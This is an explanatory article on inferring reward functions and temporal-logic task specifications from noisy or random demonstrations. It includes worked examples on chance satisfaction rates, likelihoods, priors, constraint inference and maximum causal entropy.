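# Learning rewards and task specifications from noisy or random demonstrations

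## Demonstrations, rewards, specifications and the sources of randomness

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from the observed behaviour of a demonstrator, which may be a person or a machine. The learner looks for a function that assigns a number to each step, assuming that the demonstrator seeks a high total. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead trains an agent on a given reward function. In a related problem, specification inference, the learner uses the demonstrator's behaviour to infer a rule that a whole course of action either meets or breaks, such as "reach the charger and never touch lava".

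Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Ng and Russell with introducing inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, and relate it to an older tradition in econometrics that estimates people's preferences from their choices over time. One reason to learn rewards from demonstrations is that some tasks, such as cleaning a table, are easy to demonstrate but hard to write a reward function for. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate travellers' route preferences, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

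Inferring aims from behaviour is difficult even when the behaviour is flawless. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem ill-posed because several reward functions can make the same policy optimal. Randomness makes the problem harder because demonstrators make mistakes and sensors measure their behaviour inaccurately, so a single record can fit several aims or come from an agent with no aim.

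### States, actions and trajectories

When the environment is in state s and the agent takes action a, the environment moves to state s′ with transition probability P(s′ | s, a). States, actions, transition probabilities and a reward function together make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier history does not affect the probability of the next state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state or, more generally, after each history. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states and actions, and a demonstration is a trajectory that the demonstrator produced.

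Vazquez-Chanlatte (2022), in *Specifications from Demonstrations*, works through a process with three states. The agent starts in s₀ and stops on reaching s₂. In s₀, action a₁ leaves it where it is with probability 1/5 and moves it to s₁ with probability 4/5, while action a₂ leaves it where it is with probability 9/10. The policy depends on history: the agent always opens with a₁, then picks a₁ or a₂ with equal probability, then picks a₁ with probability 1/3. Suppose it tries a₁ and stays put, tries a₂ and stays put, tries a₁ again and reaches s₁, and from there takes the only available action, which leads to s₂ for certain. The probability of that trajectory is the product, over the steps, of the policy's probability and the transition's:

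(1 × 1/5) × (1/2 × 9/10) × (1/3 × 4/5) × (1 × 1) = 3/125, or 0.024.

In each bracket the left-hand number belongs to the agent and the right-hand number to the world.

A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to each such step. Many authors also discount rewards, multiplying them by a factor below 1 for every step of delay, so that early rewards count for more. A specification is the set of trajectories that count as doing the task, with no degrees of membership.

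### Rules that need memory

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that moves around a grid of coloured tiles. It has to reach a yellow tile, where it recharges, without touching red tiles, which are lava. If it steps on a blue tile, it gets wet and must dry off on a brown tile before it recharges.

Rewards assigned to individual tiles cannot express the rule that a wet robot must dry off before recharging. The yellow tile gives the same reward whether the robot arrives wet or dry. Adding a penalty on blue and a matching bonus on brown does not help, because the total reward ignores order. The route brown, blue, yellow earns the same total as blue, brown, yellow, but the robot recharges while wet only on the first route. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues count two bits of history that the tile rewards leave out, namely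 whether the robot is wet now and whether it has ever recharged while wet.

A finite automaton is a standard way to store such history. It has a finite set of internal states, including a starting state, and a table that gives the next internal state for each combination of current internal state and symbol read. Some internal states are accepting, and the automaton accepts a sequence if it ends in one of them. Three internal states are enough for the drying rule: dry, wet and failed. A blue tile takes the automaton from dry to wet, and a brown tile takes it back to dry. If the robot reaches a yellow tile while the automaton is in wet, the automaton moves to failed and stays there. Dry and wet are accepting because the robot has not broken the rule in either state.

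Once a learner adds the automaton's internal state to the robot's position, "yellow and wet" and "yellow and dry" become different states, and an ordinary reward function can treat them differently. Reward machines, which are finite automata that output a reward at each transition, use this technique. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes them as keeping just enough memory to turn a history-dependent reward back into an ordinary one. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must visit a coffee machine and then an office. Reaching the office gives a reward of 1 if the agent has been to the coffee machine and 0 otherwise. Inference is difficult because the learner does not know beforehand which facts about the past the demonstrator's task depends on, and the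 number of states needed to store the entire past grows exponentially with its length.

Temporal logic offers a more compact notation for the same kind of rule. It adds to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not" a few operators about order in time. Computer scientists mostly treat time as discrete, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* notes, and a trajectory is then a line of separate instants at which statements hold or fail. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues need three operators: "historically" (at every step so far), "once" (at some step so far) and "since". With H for historically and P for once, the drying rule becomes

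H( (yellow ∧ P blue) ⇒ (¬blue since brown) ).

This formula means that, at every step so far, if the robot is on yellow and has ever been on blue, it has not been on blue since it was last on brown.

Besides memory, another reason to infer specifications is that a reward can favour different behaviour when the environment changes. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues fitted tile rewards to demonstrations of the simpler task of recharging and avoiding lava. With a discount factor of 0.69, the best route under those rewards avoided the lava. When they removed one charging tile, the best route under the same rewards and discount factor took a short cut through the lava to another charger. A specification that forbids lava would rule out that route on both grids. The example is constructed, and they concede that a different discount factor would have fixed it. Specifications also have drawbacks.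 A set of acceptable trajectories cannot directly express "run as fast as possible", and because specifications are discrete, a learner cannot improve a guess by small numerical adjustments as it can with a reward.

### Where chance enters

Real demonstrators do not always do the same thing in the same state, as an agent that always took the best action would, barring ties. Rawat and Rust describe two explanations. Econometricians usually assume that each person chooses the best action, but partly for reasons that the observer cannot see. Work on inverse reinforcement learning more often assumes that the agent chooses partly at random. Under a standard assumption about the hidden reasons, both lead to the same formula, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(k × value of the action). A demonstrator who follows this formula is called Boltzmann-rational, and k is the rationality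 coefficient. For example, suppose a commuter has two ways home, the motorway with value 1 and the side streets with value 0. With k = 0 the commuter chooses uniformly at random, with k = 1 the motorway has probability 0.73, and with k = 5 it has probability 0.993. One trip on the side streets is therefore weak evidence about what the commuter prefers, and how weak depends on k.

The environment can also be random. If a robot moving beside a blue tile slips into the water, the trajectory includes a visit to the water that nobody chose. The risk of slipping also affects behaviour when no slip occurs. Vazquez-Chanlatte points out that an agent that might slip has a reason to keep its distance from obstacles, even where a closer path would satisfy the task.

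Then there is the recording. Shahryari and Doshi (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, consider a learner that wants to get past a patrolling robot and can see only part of its round. For the rest it listens, and estimates from the sound of the patroller's movement where the patroller is and what it is doing. *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* (2021) has a more peaceful case, a robot that learns to sort onions by watching a person through imperfect perception. Errors of this kind can do more than blur the result. Observation noise changes the statistics of the recorded pairs of states and actions, and *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (2026) warns that one established method, applied directly to noisy records, gives inconsistent estimates, meaning estimates that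 do not settle on the true objective as the data grow. (Demonstrators can misperceive things too, as *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) observes, but a mistake of that sort shows up in what the demonstrator does and not only in the record of it.)

Finally, the learning algorithm may itself draw random numbers. The method of Parac and colleagues starts from a log that gives each event only a probability, such as 0.65 for "the agent was at the coffee machine". It randomly samples several logs from this one, in which each event either happened or didn't, so the coffee machine event appears in about 65% of them. It then learns a reward machine from these samples. Neural networks add more random draws because they are usually trained on small random batches of the data. A random seed fixes all these draws, so running the program again with a new seed changes them but not the demonstrations.

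### Likelihood, prior and posterior

The figure of 0.65 comes from a calculation that also serves for inferring aims. Parac and colleagues take a grid of 108 cells, two of which hold coffee machines, and a sensor that is right 99% of the time, both when there is coffee and when there is none. The sensor fires. Before it fired, the probability of coffee was 2/108; this is the prior. The likelihood is the probability of the observation under each hypothesis, here 0.99 if there is coffee and 0.01 if there is not. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the products to sum to 1:

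(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65.

The result is the posterior, the probability of coffee given the signal. It is far below 99% because cells without coffee are so common that even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms.

When a learner infers a demonstrator's aim, the hypotheses are reward functions or specifications, and the observation is a set of trajectories. The likelihood of an aim is the probability that a demonstrator with that aim would have produced those trajectories. If the demonstrations are independent, this is the product of their separate probabilities. Computing the likelihood requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how an aim produces actions, including errors. Boltzmann rationality is one such model. If the learner knows the transition probabilities and observes every state and action correctly, the transition factors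 are the same for every candidate aim and cancel when the learner compares two aims. One common likelihood for specifications also depends on how often random actions would satisfy the specification.

The choice of prior matters because a reward can fit the demonstrations perfectly and still be useless for predicting anything new. Vazquez-Chanlatte notes that in a deterministic environment, a sufficiently expressive class of reward functions contains one that rewards exactly the demonstrated trajectories. A learner cannot give every specification the same prior probability, because no uniform distribution exists over an infinite list. A common choice is a prior that favours specifications with short descriptions.

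### Too little data and non-identifiability

A posterior can stay spread over several aims for two reasons, which need different remedies. The first is sampling uncertainty, which comes from having too little data and shrinks with more data of the same kind. Suppose that the commuter takes the motorway on 7 evenings out of 10. With k = 1, the estimate of how much more the motorway is worth than the side streets is ln(7/3), or about 0.85, with a standard error of roughly 0.7. After 1,000 evenings in the same proportion, the standard error would be roughly 0.07.

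No number of evenings will reveal the value of either route by itself, because only the difference between the two values enters the formula. Values of 0.85 and 0 give the same choice probabilities as 10.85 and 10. Rawat and Rust state the general point for sequential choice, that a policy fixes the differences between the values of actions in a state but not their level. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that when two rewards give the data the same distribution, no estimator that uses the data alone can distinguish them. The reward is then not identifiable. Vazquez-Chanlatte uses the extreme case of a constant reward, which makes every policy optimal, so a learner who assumes only optimal behaviour can never rule it out. In problems with many steps, potential shaping, which changes the reward using a number attached to each state, also produces indistinguishable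 rewards.

If two aims assign the same probability to every possible set of demonstrations, their likelihoods cancel in Bayes' rule, and the ratio of their posterior probabilities equals their prior ratio, however many trajectories are observed. More data can concentrate the posterior on the group of aims that fit the demonstrations. A preference within that group can come only from the prior or from a different kind of observation, such as the demonstrator's behaviour in another environment.

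### A panel with four buttons

In a small example, a panel has four buttons (green, red, blue and white), and a demonstrator presses three times, with repeats allowed. Every press registers correctly. A trajectory is a sequence of three colours, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible trajectories. The example has three candidate specifications.

The sequences that satisfy "green at least once" are easiest to count by subtracting those without green from the total of 64. Without green, each of the three presses can be any of three colours, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 sequences. The other 64 − 27 = 37 satisfy the rule.

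"Green, later blue" requires a green press followed, immediately or not, by a blue one. If the first green comes at the first press, at least one of the remaining two presses must be blue. Of the 16 combinations for those two presses, 9 have no blue, which leaves 7. If the first green comes at the second press, the first press can be any of the other three colours and the last must be blue, which adds 3. If the first green comes at the third press, no blue can follow, so the total is 10. This rule depends on order, and an automaton for it has three internal states: no green yet, green without a later blue, and done.

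"Never red" leaves three colours for each press, so 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 sequences satisfy it. The sequence green, white, blue meets all three rules, while blue, green, white meets "green at least once" and "never red" but breaks "green, later blue".

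## How a trajectory can satisfy a specification by chance

The sequence green, white, blue satisfies all three candidate rules for the panel, but someone pressing buttons at random could also have produced it. The chance satisfaction rate of a specification is the probability that uniformly random actions satisfy it in a given environment. On the panel, it is 37/64 (0.58) for "green at least once", 27/64 (0.42) for "never red", and 10/64 (0.16) for "green, later blue". More than half of random trajectories contain green, so one trajectory that contains it is weak evidence that the demonstrator wanted green.

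Repeated successes are stronger evidence, especially for a rule that is hard to satisfy by chance. The probability that three independent random trajectories all contain green is 0.19, the cube of 37/64. The probability that they all satisfy "green, later blue" is 0.004.

A coincidence that improbable is hard to believe if the learner had this one rule in mind beforehand. Usually, though, the learner picks a rule from a long list after seeing the demonstrations. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested their method on a list of 930 candidates. If each were as hard to satisfy by chance as "green, later blue", three random trajectories from a demonstrator with no aim would satisfy about 3.5 of them on average, whether or not the candidates overlap. A fourth random trajectory would lower the average to 0.55, and a fifth to 0.09. If each candidate were only as hard to satisfy as "green at least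 once", it would take thirteen random trajectories to bring the average below one.

### From a success rate to a likelihood

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues derive a likelihood that accounts for chance satisfaction. Their behavioural model assumes only that a demonstrator pursuing a specification φ satisfies it with some probability p, the success rate. Many policies have the same success rate. A demonstrator who wants green might always press it first, always press it last, or vary. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues choose among these possibilities using the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the distribution that spreads probability as evenly as the known facts allow. Any other choice would assume a habit, such as pressing green first, for which the learner has no evidence.

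On the panel, this means dividing p equally among the sequences that satisfy the rule and 1 − p equally among those that break it. In other environments, the transitions make some trajectories more probable than others even when the agent chooses every action at random. Let w(ξ) be the product of the transition probabilities along a trajectory ξ, and let φ(ξ) be 1 if ξ satisfies the specification and 0 if it does not. The model is

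Pr(ξ | φ) = w(ξ) × exp(λ φ(ξ)) / Z.

Here λ sets how strongly the demonstrator favours trajectories that satisfy φ, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. To find both numbers, write W₁ for the sum of w(ξ) over all trajectories that satisfy φ, and W₀ for the sum over all the others. The satisfying trajectories must have total probability p, and the others 1 − p:

exp(λ) × W₁ / Z = p

W₀ / Z = 1 − p

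The upper equation gives exp(λ)/Z = p/W₁, so a satisfying trajectory has probability w(ξ) × p/W₁. The lower equation gives 1/Z = (1 − p)/W₀, so a failing trajectory has probability w(ξ) × (1 − p)/W₀.

It remains to replace the two sums with something the learner can interpret. If every state offers the same number of actions, uniformly random actions produce ξ with probability w(ξ)/(W₁ + W₀), and the chance satisfaction rate, q, is W₁/(W₁ + W₀). Substituting these gives the final form:

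Pr(ξ | φ) = Pr(ξ under random actions) × p/q, if ξ satisfies φ

Pr(ξ | φ) = Pr(ξ under random actions) × (1 − p)/(1 − q), if ξ does not satisfy φ

When the learner compares two candidate specifications, the probability that random actions would produce the demonstrations cancels. The comparison then depends only on which demonstrations satisfy each specification, how often random actions would satisfy it, and how reliable the demonstrator is.

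If p equals q, both ratios are 1, so a purely random demonstrator provides no information about φ. A learner who knows the demonstrator is random keeps its prior. A learner who wrongly assumes the demonstrator always succeeds will still shift its beliefs towards whichever demanding rules the trajectories happen to satisfy.

Vazquez-Chanlatte also derives λ = ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q)). For a random demonstrator, λ is zero. For a success rate of 0.9, it is 1.9 if the rule is "green at least once" and 3.9 if the rule is "green, later blue", because a demonstrator needs a stronger bias to reach the same success rate at a harder task. The derivation is accurate only where random transitions have little effect on what the demonstrator does next. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) avoids this restriction by using maximum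 causal entropy.

### The panel under this likelihood

Suppose the demonstrator always succeeds (p = 1) and presses green, white, blue. Random pressing produces this sequence with probability 1/64. Its likelihood under "green at least once" is 1/64 × 64/37 = 1/37. The same calculation gives these values for the other rules.

| Hypothesis | Sequences that satisfy it | Chance satisfaction rate | Likelihood of green, white, blue | Probability that three random trajectories all satisfy it |
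|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green, later blue | 10 | 0.16 | 1/10 | 0.004 |
| Never red | 27 | 0.42 | 1/27 | 0.08 |
| Green at least once | 37 | 0.58 | 1/37 | 0.19 |
| Random pressing | 64 | 1 | 1/64 | 1 |

If the learner starts with a prior of 1/4 on each row, the posterior after one demonstration is 0.56 for "green, later blue", 0.21 for "never red", 0.15 for "green at least once" and 0.09 for random pressing. The most demanding rule is now the most probable, but only slightly more probable than the other three rows combined.

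Vazquez-Chanlatte notes that in a deterministic environment this likelihood coincides with the "size principle" from research on concept learning, under which the probability of drawing a particular example of a concept is inversely proportional to the number of examples it has. A simulated experiment by Shah, Kamath and colleagues, in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018), shows what happens when a learner leaves the size principle out. An agent visited four points in a fixed order while avoiding five threats, whose positions changed at random between demonstrations. One version of the learner used a likelihood of 1 − ε for any rule that a demonstration satisfied and ε for any rule that it broke, however demanding the rule was. The other version used a likelihood that doubled with every clause in the rule.

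With the likelihood that ignored the number of clauses, the learner put more posterior probability on simple, uninformative rules that all the demonstrations satisfied. With the doubling likelihood, it favoured more complex rules that described the task. Adding demonstrations reduced the number of distinct rules in the posterior only with the doubling likelihood.

Doubling the likelihood for each clause is a rough substitute for using the chance satisfaction rate. It assumes that random behaviour satisfies each clause half the time, independently of the others, so the learner doesn't need to model the environment. But a fixed order of four points contains six clauses of the form "A before B", so each demonstration multiplies the likelihood by 2⁶, or 64. An agent that visited the four points in random order would get the order right once in 24 attempts, which would justify a factor of only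 24.

### The score for several demonstrations

With m independent demonstrations, of which N satisfy φ, the logarithm of the likelihood is

N ln(p/q) + (m − N) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

plus a term that is the same for every specification. The learner seldom knows p. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues estimate it by the observed share of successes, N/m, which is reasonable if the demonstrations are representative of what the demonstrator usually does. The expression then becomes

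score(φ) = m × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

The part in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the demonstrator's success rate and the chance satisfaction rate. It is zero when the two rates are equal and grows as the gap between them widens.

This approximation gives a rule and its opposite the same score. Suppose that 9 of 10 demonstrations on the panel contain green. For "green at least once", p is 0.9 and q is 0.58, and the score is 2.5. For "never green", p is 0.1 and q is 0.42, and the score is also 2.5. The KL divergence measures how far the demonstrator is from chance but not in which direction, so it cannot distinguish a demonstrator who is good at pressing green from one who is bad at avoiding it. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore assume that the demonstrator does at least as well as random actions, and give zero probability to any specification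 for which p is below q. This eliminates "never green", which would be a mistake if the demonstrator was trying to avoid green and someone had swapped the labels on the buttons.

When every demonstration satisfies the rule, the score simplifies to m × ln(1/q). The value of exp(−score) is then qᵐ, the probability that m random trajectories all satisfy the rule. For three successes at "green, later blue", this is the 0.004 in the table. Vazquez-Chanlatte extends this interpretation to mixed results with Sanov's theorem, which describes how fast the probability of an atypical random sample falls as the sample grows. A high score means the demonstrations would be very atypical of random actions.

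The score doesn't account for the number of candidates the learner has tried, but a prior can. If the learner gives random pressing a prior of 1/2 and divides the other half equally among 930 candidates, the odds of any one candidate against random pressing start at 1 to 930. Three successes at a rule as demanding as "green, later blue" multiply those odds by 262, which still leaves random pressing about 3.5 times as probable as the rule. After five successes, the odds favor the rule by 11.5 to 1.

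### Searching 930 candidates

In the 2018 experiment, a robot on the grid of coloured tiles already had instructions to recharge and avoid lava, but not to dry off before recharging. A human operator supplied five demonstrations. Each candidate specification combined the known instructions with one further requirement, which the experimenters generated from the four tile colours and the temporal operators "historically", "once" and "since". They removed the requirements that no trajectory could satisfy, which left 930 candidates. Some were odd, such as one that required the robot to be wet before entering lava.

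A program can quickly check whether five trajectories satisfy a formula. Calculating the chance satisfaction rate is much harder because it requires adding up the probabilities of all random trajectories that satisfy the formula, and no known efficient method works in every case. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues first made rough estimates by simulating random behaviour. They then calculated exact values using a binary decision diagram, a compressed representation of all possible trajectories, in an average of 0.4 seconds per candidate.

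To avoid calculating this rate 930 times, they ordered the candidates by inclusion. On the panel, every sequence that satisfies "green, later blue" also satisfies "green at least once", so the first specification is included in the second and cannot have a higher chance satisfaction rate. If both fit the same number of demonstrations, they have the same p, and the narrower one scores at least as high because its q is no higher, so the learner can skip the broader one without calculating its rate. A broader specification can score higher only if it fits a demonstration that the narrower one does not.

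The search starts from the specification that no trajectory satisfies and moves to broader ones. It calculates a candidate's chance satisfaction rate only when the candidate fits more demonstrations than each of the narrower candidates directly below it. With five demonstrations, a candidate can fit anywhere from zero to five, so at most six candidates along any chain of increasingly broad specifications need the calculation.

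The search calculated 172 rates, about 18% of the total, and took about 95 seconds. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues report a roughly 5.5-fold gain over checking every candidate. The highest-scoring requirement was exactly the drying rule. In a separate step, a logic solver works out which candidates include which others. This step can be slow, but the learner doesn't have to repeat it when only the environment changes.

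This shows that the method can work, on one grid and with a candidate list that contained the right answer. It does not measure how often the method would be wrong. The search returns the highest-scoring candidate whatever the demonstrations are, and with 930 candidates, some will almost always have an observed success rate above their chance rate. Five random trajectories would therefore usually produce a rule too, though probably with a lower score.

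### Narrow rules and the need for a prior

A problem with dividing by the chance satisfaction rate is that it favors the narrowest specification that fits the demonstrations. For the demonstration green, white, blue, the narrowest specification on the panel allows only that sequence. Its chance satisfaction rate is 1/64, so if the demonstrator always succeeds, the likelihood is 1/64 × 64, or 1, which is the highest possible. The likelihood under "green, later blue" is only 1/10. More demonstrations do not solve this. If the demonstrator presses three different sequences, a specification that lists exactly those three gives each a likelihood of 1/3. The likelihood of all three is then 1/27, compared with 1/1000 under "green, later blue".

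Vazquez-Chanlatte describes this as overfitting, and notes that it follows whenever two specifications fit the same demonstrations and one includes the other. A learner that relies on likelihood alone will always choose the narrower one and predict that the demonstrator will only repeat what it has already done. His remedy is a prior that falls exponentially with the length of a specification's description. (In a random environment the pressure towards narrow rules is weaker, because forbidding too much can make the demonstrator's actions look reckless.)

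A simple coding scheme for the panel shows how such a prior works. The prior probability of a specification halves with every bit needed to write it down. Naming one of the four button colours takes two bits, and so does stating the kind of rule, so "green, later blue" takes six bits. A list of allowed sequences takes two bits plus six for each sequence in it. After one demonstration, the list has a prior of 1/256 and a likelihood of 1, while "green, later blue" has a prior of 1/64 and a likelihood of 1/10, so the list is 2.5 times as probable. After two different demonstrations that satisfy the rule, the rule is 10 times as probable as the list, and after three it is more than 400 times as probable, because each new sequence adds six bits to the list and none to the rule.

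The 2018 experiment instead treated all 930 candidates as equally probable. Its list excluded narrow specifications, because its short formulas about colours could not describe five particular routes across a grid. Shah and colleagues also limit what a rule can express. Their rules are conjunctions of clauses, each stating that a condition must always hold, that a subtask must eventually get done, or that one subtask must come before another. Their prior includes each available "always" or "eventually" clause with probability 0.8, so for these clauses it favours longer rules.

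Shah and colleagues tried several priors over the order of subtasks, and the choice affected what the learner inferred. One prior divided the subtasks at random into separate chains, with a fixed order inside each chain and none between them. Another arranged them in trees, where each subtask had to come before everything on the branches below it, which made long sequences more probable. They compared the two on recordings of people setting a dinner table with up to eight pieces, where the large plate had to go down first, then the small plate, then the bowl. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, report that with the chain prior, the true rule was always among the five most probable candidates. With the tree prior and all 71 demonstrations, the most probable rule also required the fork to go down before the spoon. The task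 did not require this, but participants had done it in all but four demonstrations.

In the simulation with four points in a fixed order, the tree prior recovered more of the correct order from a few demonstrations than the chain prior did. With more demonstrations, the chain prior led to the exact rule, while the tree prior still failed to do so after 30. When the task had five points and no required order, both priors led to the right answer from ten demonstrations on, but the tree prior left more of the posterior probability on rules with needless ordering clauses. The number of demonstrations needed therefore depends partly on how well the prior suits the task.

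The 2021 version also learns from trajectories labelled as unacceptable, which can counteract the preference for narrow rules. For example, the sequence red, red, white, labelled "wrong", breaks all three panel rules. As before, if wrong examples come at random from the sequences that break the true rule, the likelihood is 1/27 under "green at least once", 1/37 under "never red" and 1/54 under "green, later blue". The broadest rule now has the highest likelihood because the fewest sequences break it. The effect is smaller than that of a positive example, and it almost vanishes for rules with many clauses, since nearly every random trajectory breaks them.

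### Counting violations and excluding trajectories

Other methods also compare the demonstrator with a reference agent but measure the difference differently. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, count violations. The violation cost of a trajectory is the smallest number of steps that must be deleted for the rest to satisfy the formula, with later steps counting for less. They subtract the expected cost of a uniformly random agent from the cost of the demonstrations and look for formulas that minimize the result. On the panel, ignoring the discount for later steps, a random presser violates "never red" 0.75 times per trajectory on average, and the demonstration green, white, blue never violates it, so the result is −0.75. A formula that is always true scores zero, because neither the demonstrator nor the random agent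 ever violates it.

Violation counts are more informative than a simple pass or fail when a demonstrator almost keeps to a rule. A demonstrator who presses red once in a thousand presses breaks "never red", as does one who presses it every time, but their violation counts are very different. However, a violation count is not a likelihood, so it cannot be combined with a prior to give probabilities. Kasenberg and Scheutz instead use the number of symbols in a formula as a second criterion, and keep every formula that no other formula beats on both. The user then has to decide how much accuracy to trade for simplicity.

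In one of Kasenberg and Scheutz's tests, a cleaning robot followed the rule "keep vacuuming until the room is clean" while managing its battery. The environment was deterministic and the three demonstrations were identical. All 20 runs returned "the room is always clean" and "the room always eventually becomes clean", and none returned the robot's actual rule. The second formula scored better than the actual rule and had three symbols instead of five. Kasenberg and Scheutz say the simpler formulas arguably describe the behaviour better, since they lead to identical trajectories. That is fair if the aim is to predict what this robot will do in this room, but not if the aim is to recover the rule it was following. In another test, where the right action succeeded only 1% of the time, scoring by actions recovered the true rule in all 20 runs, while scoring by visited states mostly returned a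 formula that nothing can satisfy.

The method is also slow. The cleaning problem has only 77 states, yet a run took between five and nine hours on average, depending on the version. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues attribute the slowness to tracking every combination of an environment state and an automaton state. Their own likelihood depends only on the success rate and the chance satisfaction rate, and a learner can estimate both without building that combined model.

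Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the random agent with one that seeks a known reward. They look for constraints, meaning states, actions or features that the demonstrator must avoid. In a deterministic environment, their model makes the probability of each allowed trajectory proportional to the exponential of its total reward. If a constraint removes trajectories with a combined probability of E, each remaining trajectory becomes 1/(1 − E) times as probable. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the largest combined probability without excluding any demonstration.

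If all rewards are equal, 1 − E is the chance satisfaction rate, and the likelihood is the one derived above for a demonstrator who always succeeds. Unequal rewards change the strength of the evidence. If pressing red on the panel gives a reward of ln 7 and pressing any other button gives none, an unconstrained demonstrator would press red with probability 0.7 each time and avoid it three times in a row with probability 0.027. The sequence green, white, blue is then 37 times as probable under "never red" as under no constraint, compared with only 2.4 times without the reward for red.

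A learner therefore cannot detect a ban on something the demonstrator would not have done anyway. Scobee and Sastry tested the method on an 81-cell grid where agents travelled from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. The true constraints included a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The method did not infer this ban from 100 demonstrations, because agents heading for that goal would hardly ever make such a move.

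Learning constraints can also produce rules that are too narrow. If the learner may forbid any combination of states and actions, it maximizes the likelihood by forbidding everything that the demonstrations do not contain. Scobee and Sastry instead add one simple constraint at a time, choosing the one that excludes the most remaining probability. They stop when the next constraint would reduce the KL divergence between the observed and predicted trajectory distributions by less than a set threshold. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predictions matched the data closely, but many of the inferred constraints were false. More demonstrations or a higher threshold reduced the share of false constraints.

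They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They learned the reward function from walks without the obstacle, and then inferred which cells of the floor people were avoiding. The method placed constraints in the middle of the obstacle, and three where there was nothing to avoid. It can only infer a constraint that every demonstration respects, so a single recorded step onto a forbidden cell prevents it from inferring that the cell is forbidden.

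## Telling bad luck from intent when the environment is random

A demonstrator who breaks a rule may have been unlucky. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia give the example of a robot that should reach a yellow tile without touching a red one. Wind pushes the robot off course and the recorded path fails, but a person who sees which way it was steering can still guess the task. A learner can make the same guess only if its likelihood separates the agent's choices from their results. The likelihood in the previous section depends only on whether a trajectory satisfies the specification, so a careful attempt that fails counts as much against the specification as a reckless one.

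### Maximum causal entropy

That likelihood came from applying the principle of maximum entropy to whole trajectories, which include the environment's random moves as well as the agent's actions. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split the entropy of a trajectory into two parts:

entropy of the trajectory = entropy of the transitions + causal entropy of the actions.

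A model that maximizes total entropy favours actions with uncertain results, because random transitions add to that total. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls this addition a "bonus entropy" and warns that it can produce policies that steer the agent toward the most unpredictable parts of the environment.

Multiplying each trajectory by its transition probabilities, as the previous section did, does not solve the problem. In an example from Gleave and Toyer, an agent can take a safe two-step route to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. If each reward comes once and without discounting, the shortcut is worth −49.5 on average. But the model gives its lucky outcome a weight of 1/2 × exp(1) and its unlucky outcome a weight of 1/2 × exp(−100), which is practically zero. It therefore predicts that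 agents take the shortcut a third of the time and almost always reach the goal when they do.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, proposed maximizing only the causal entropy of the actions. This is the sum, over the steps, of the uncertainty about the next action given the states and actions so far:

H(actions ‖ states) = Σₜ H(aₜ | s₁, …, sₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁).

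Ordinary conditional entropy would also condition each action on later states, as if the agent knew in advance where it would slip. Ziebart and colleagues prove that, among all predictions that use only past information, the policy with maximum causal entropy has the smallest worst-case log loss over all behavior that matches the observed statistics, such as the success rate. This result justifies the policy as a cautious forecast, but it doesn't show that demonstrators behave this way.

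In a deterministic environment, the transitions have no entropy and the two principles agree. The results for the panel of buttons therefore stand.

### The recursion and one decision

For a specification, the agent's only reward comes at the end of the trajectory. With k for the rationality coefficient and φ(ξ) again equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia calculate the policy backwards from the last step:

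V(ξ) = k × φ(ξ), if ξ is complete

Q(ξ, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(ξ followed by a and s′), summing over next states s′

V(ξ) = ln Σ exp(Q(ξ, a)), summing over actions a, if ξ is incomplete

Pr(a | ξ) = exp(Q(ξ, a) − V(ξ))

The second line averages over chance events, which the agent cannot control, and the third takes a "soft" maximum over the agent's actions. Replacing the soft maximum with an ordinary one gives the Bellman recursion, the standard method for computing an optimal policy, so this version is called the soft Bellman recursion.

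Suppose the agent makes a single decision. Action A reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and action B with probability 0.1. The demonstrator picks A and misses. With k = 5, Q is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for A and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for B, so the probability of choosing A is

exp(4.5) / (exp(4.5) + exp(0.5)) ≈ 0.98.

The failed attempt has probability 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.098 under "reach the goal" and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 under random choice. The attempt is about twice as likely under "reach the goal", even though it does not reach the goal.

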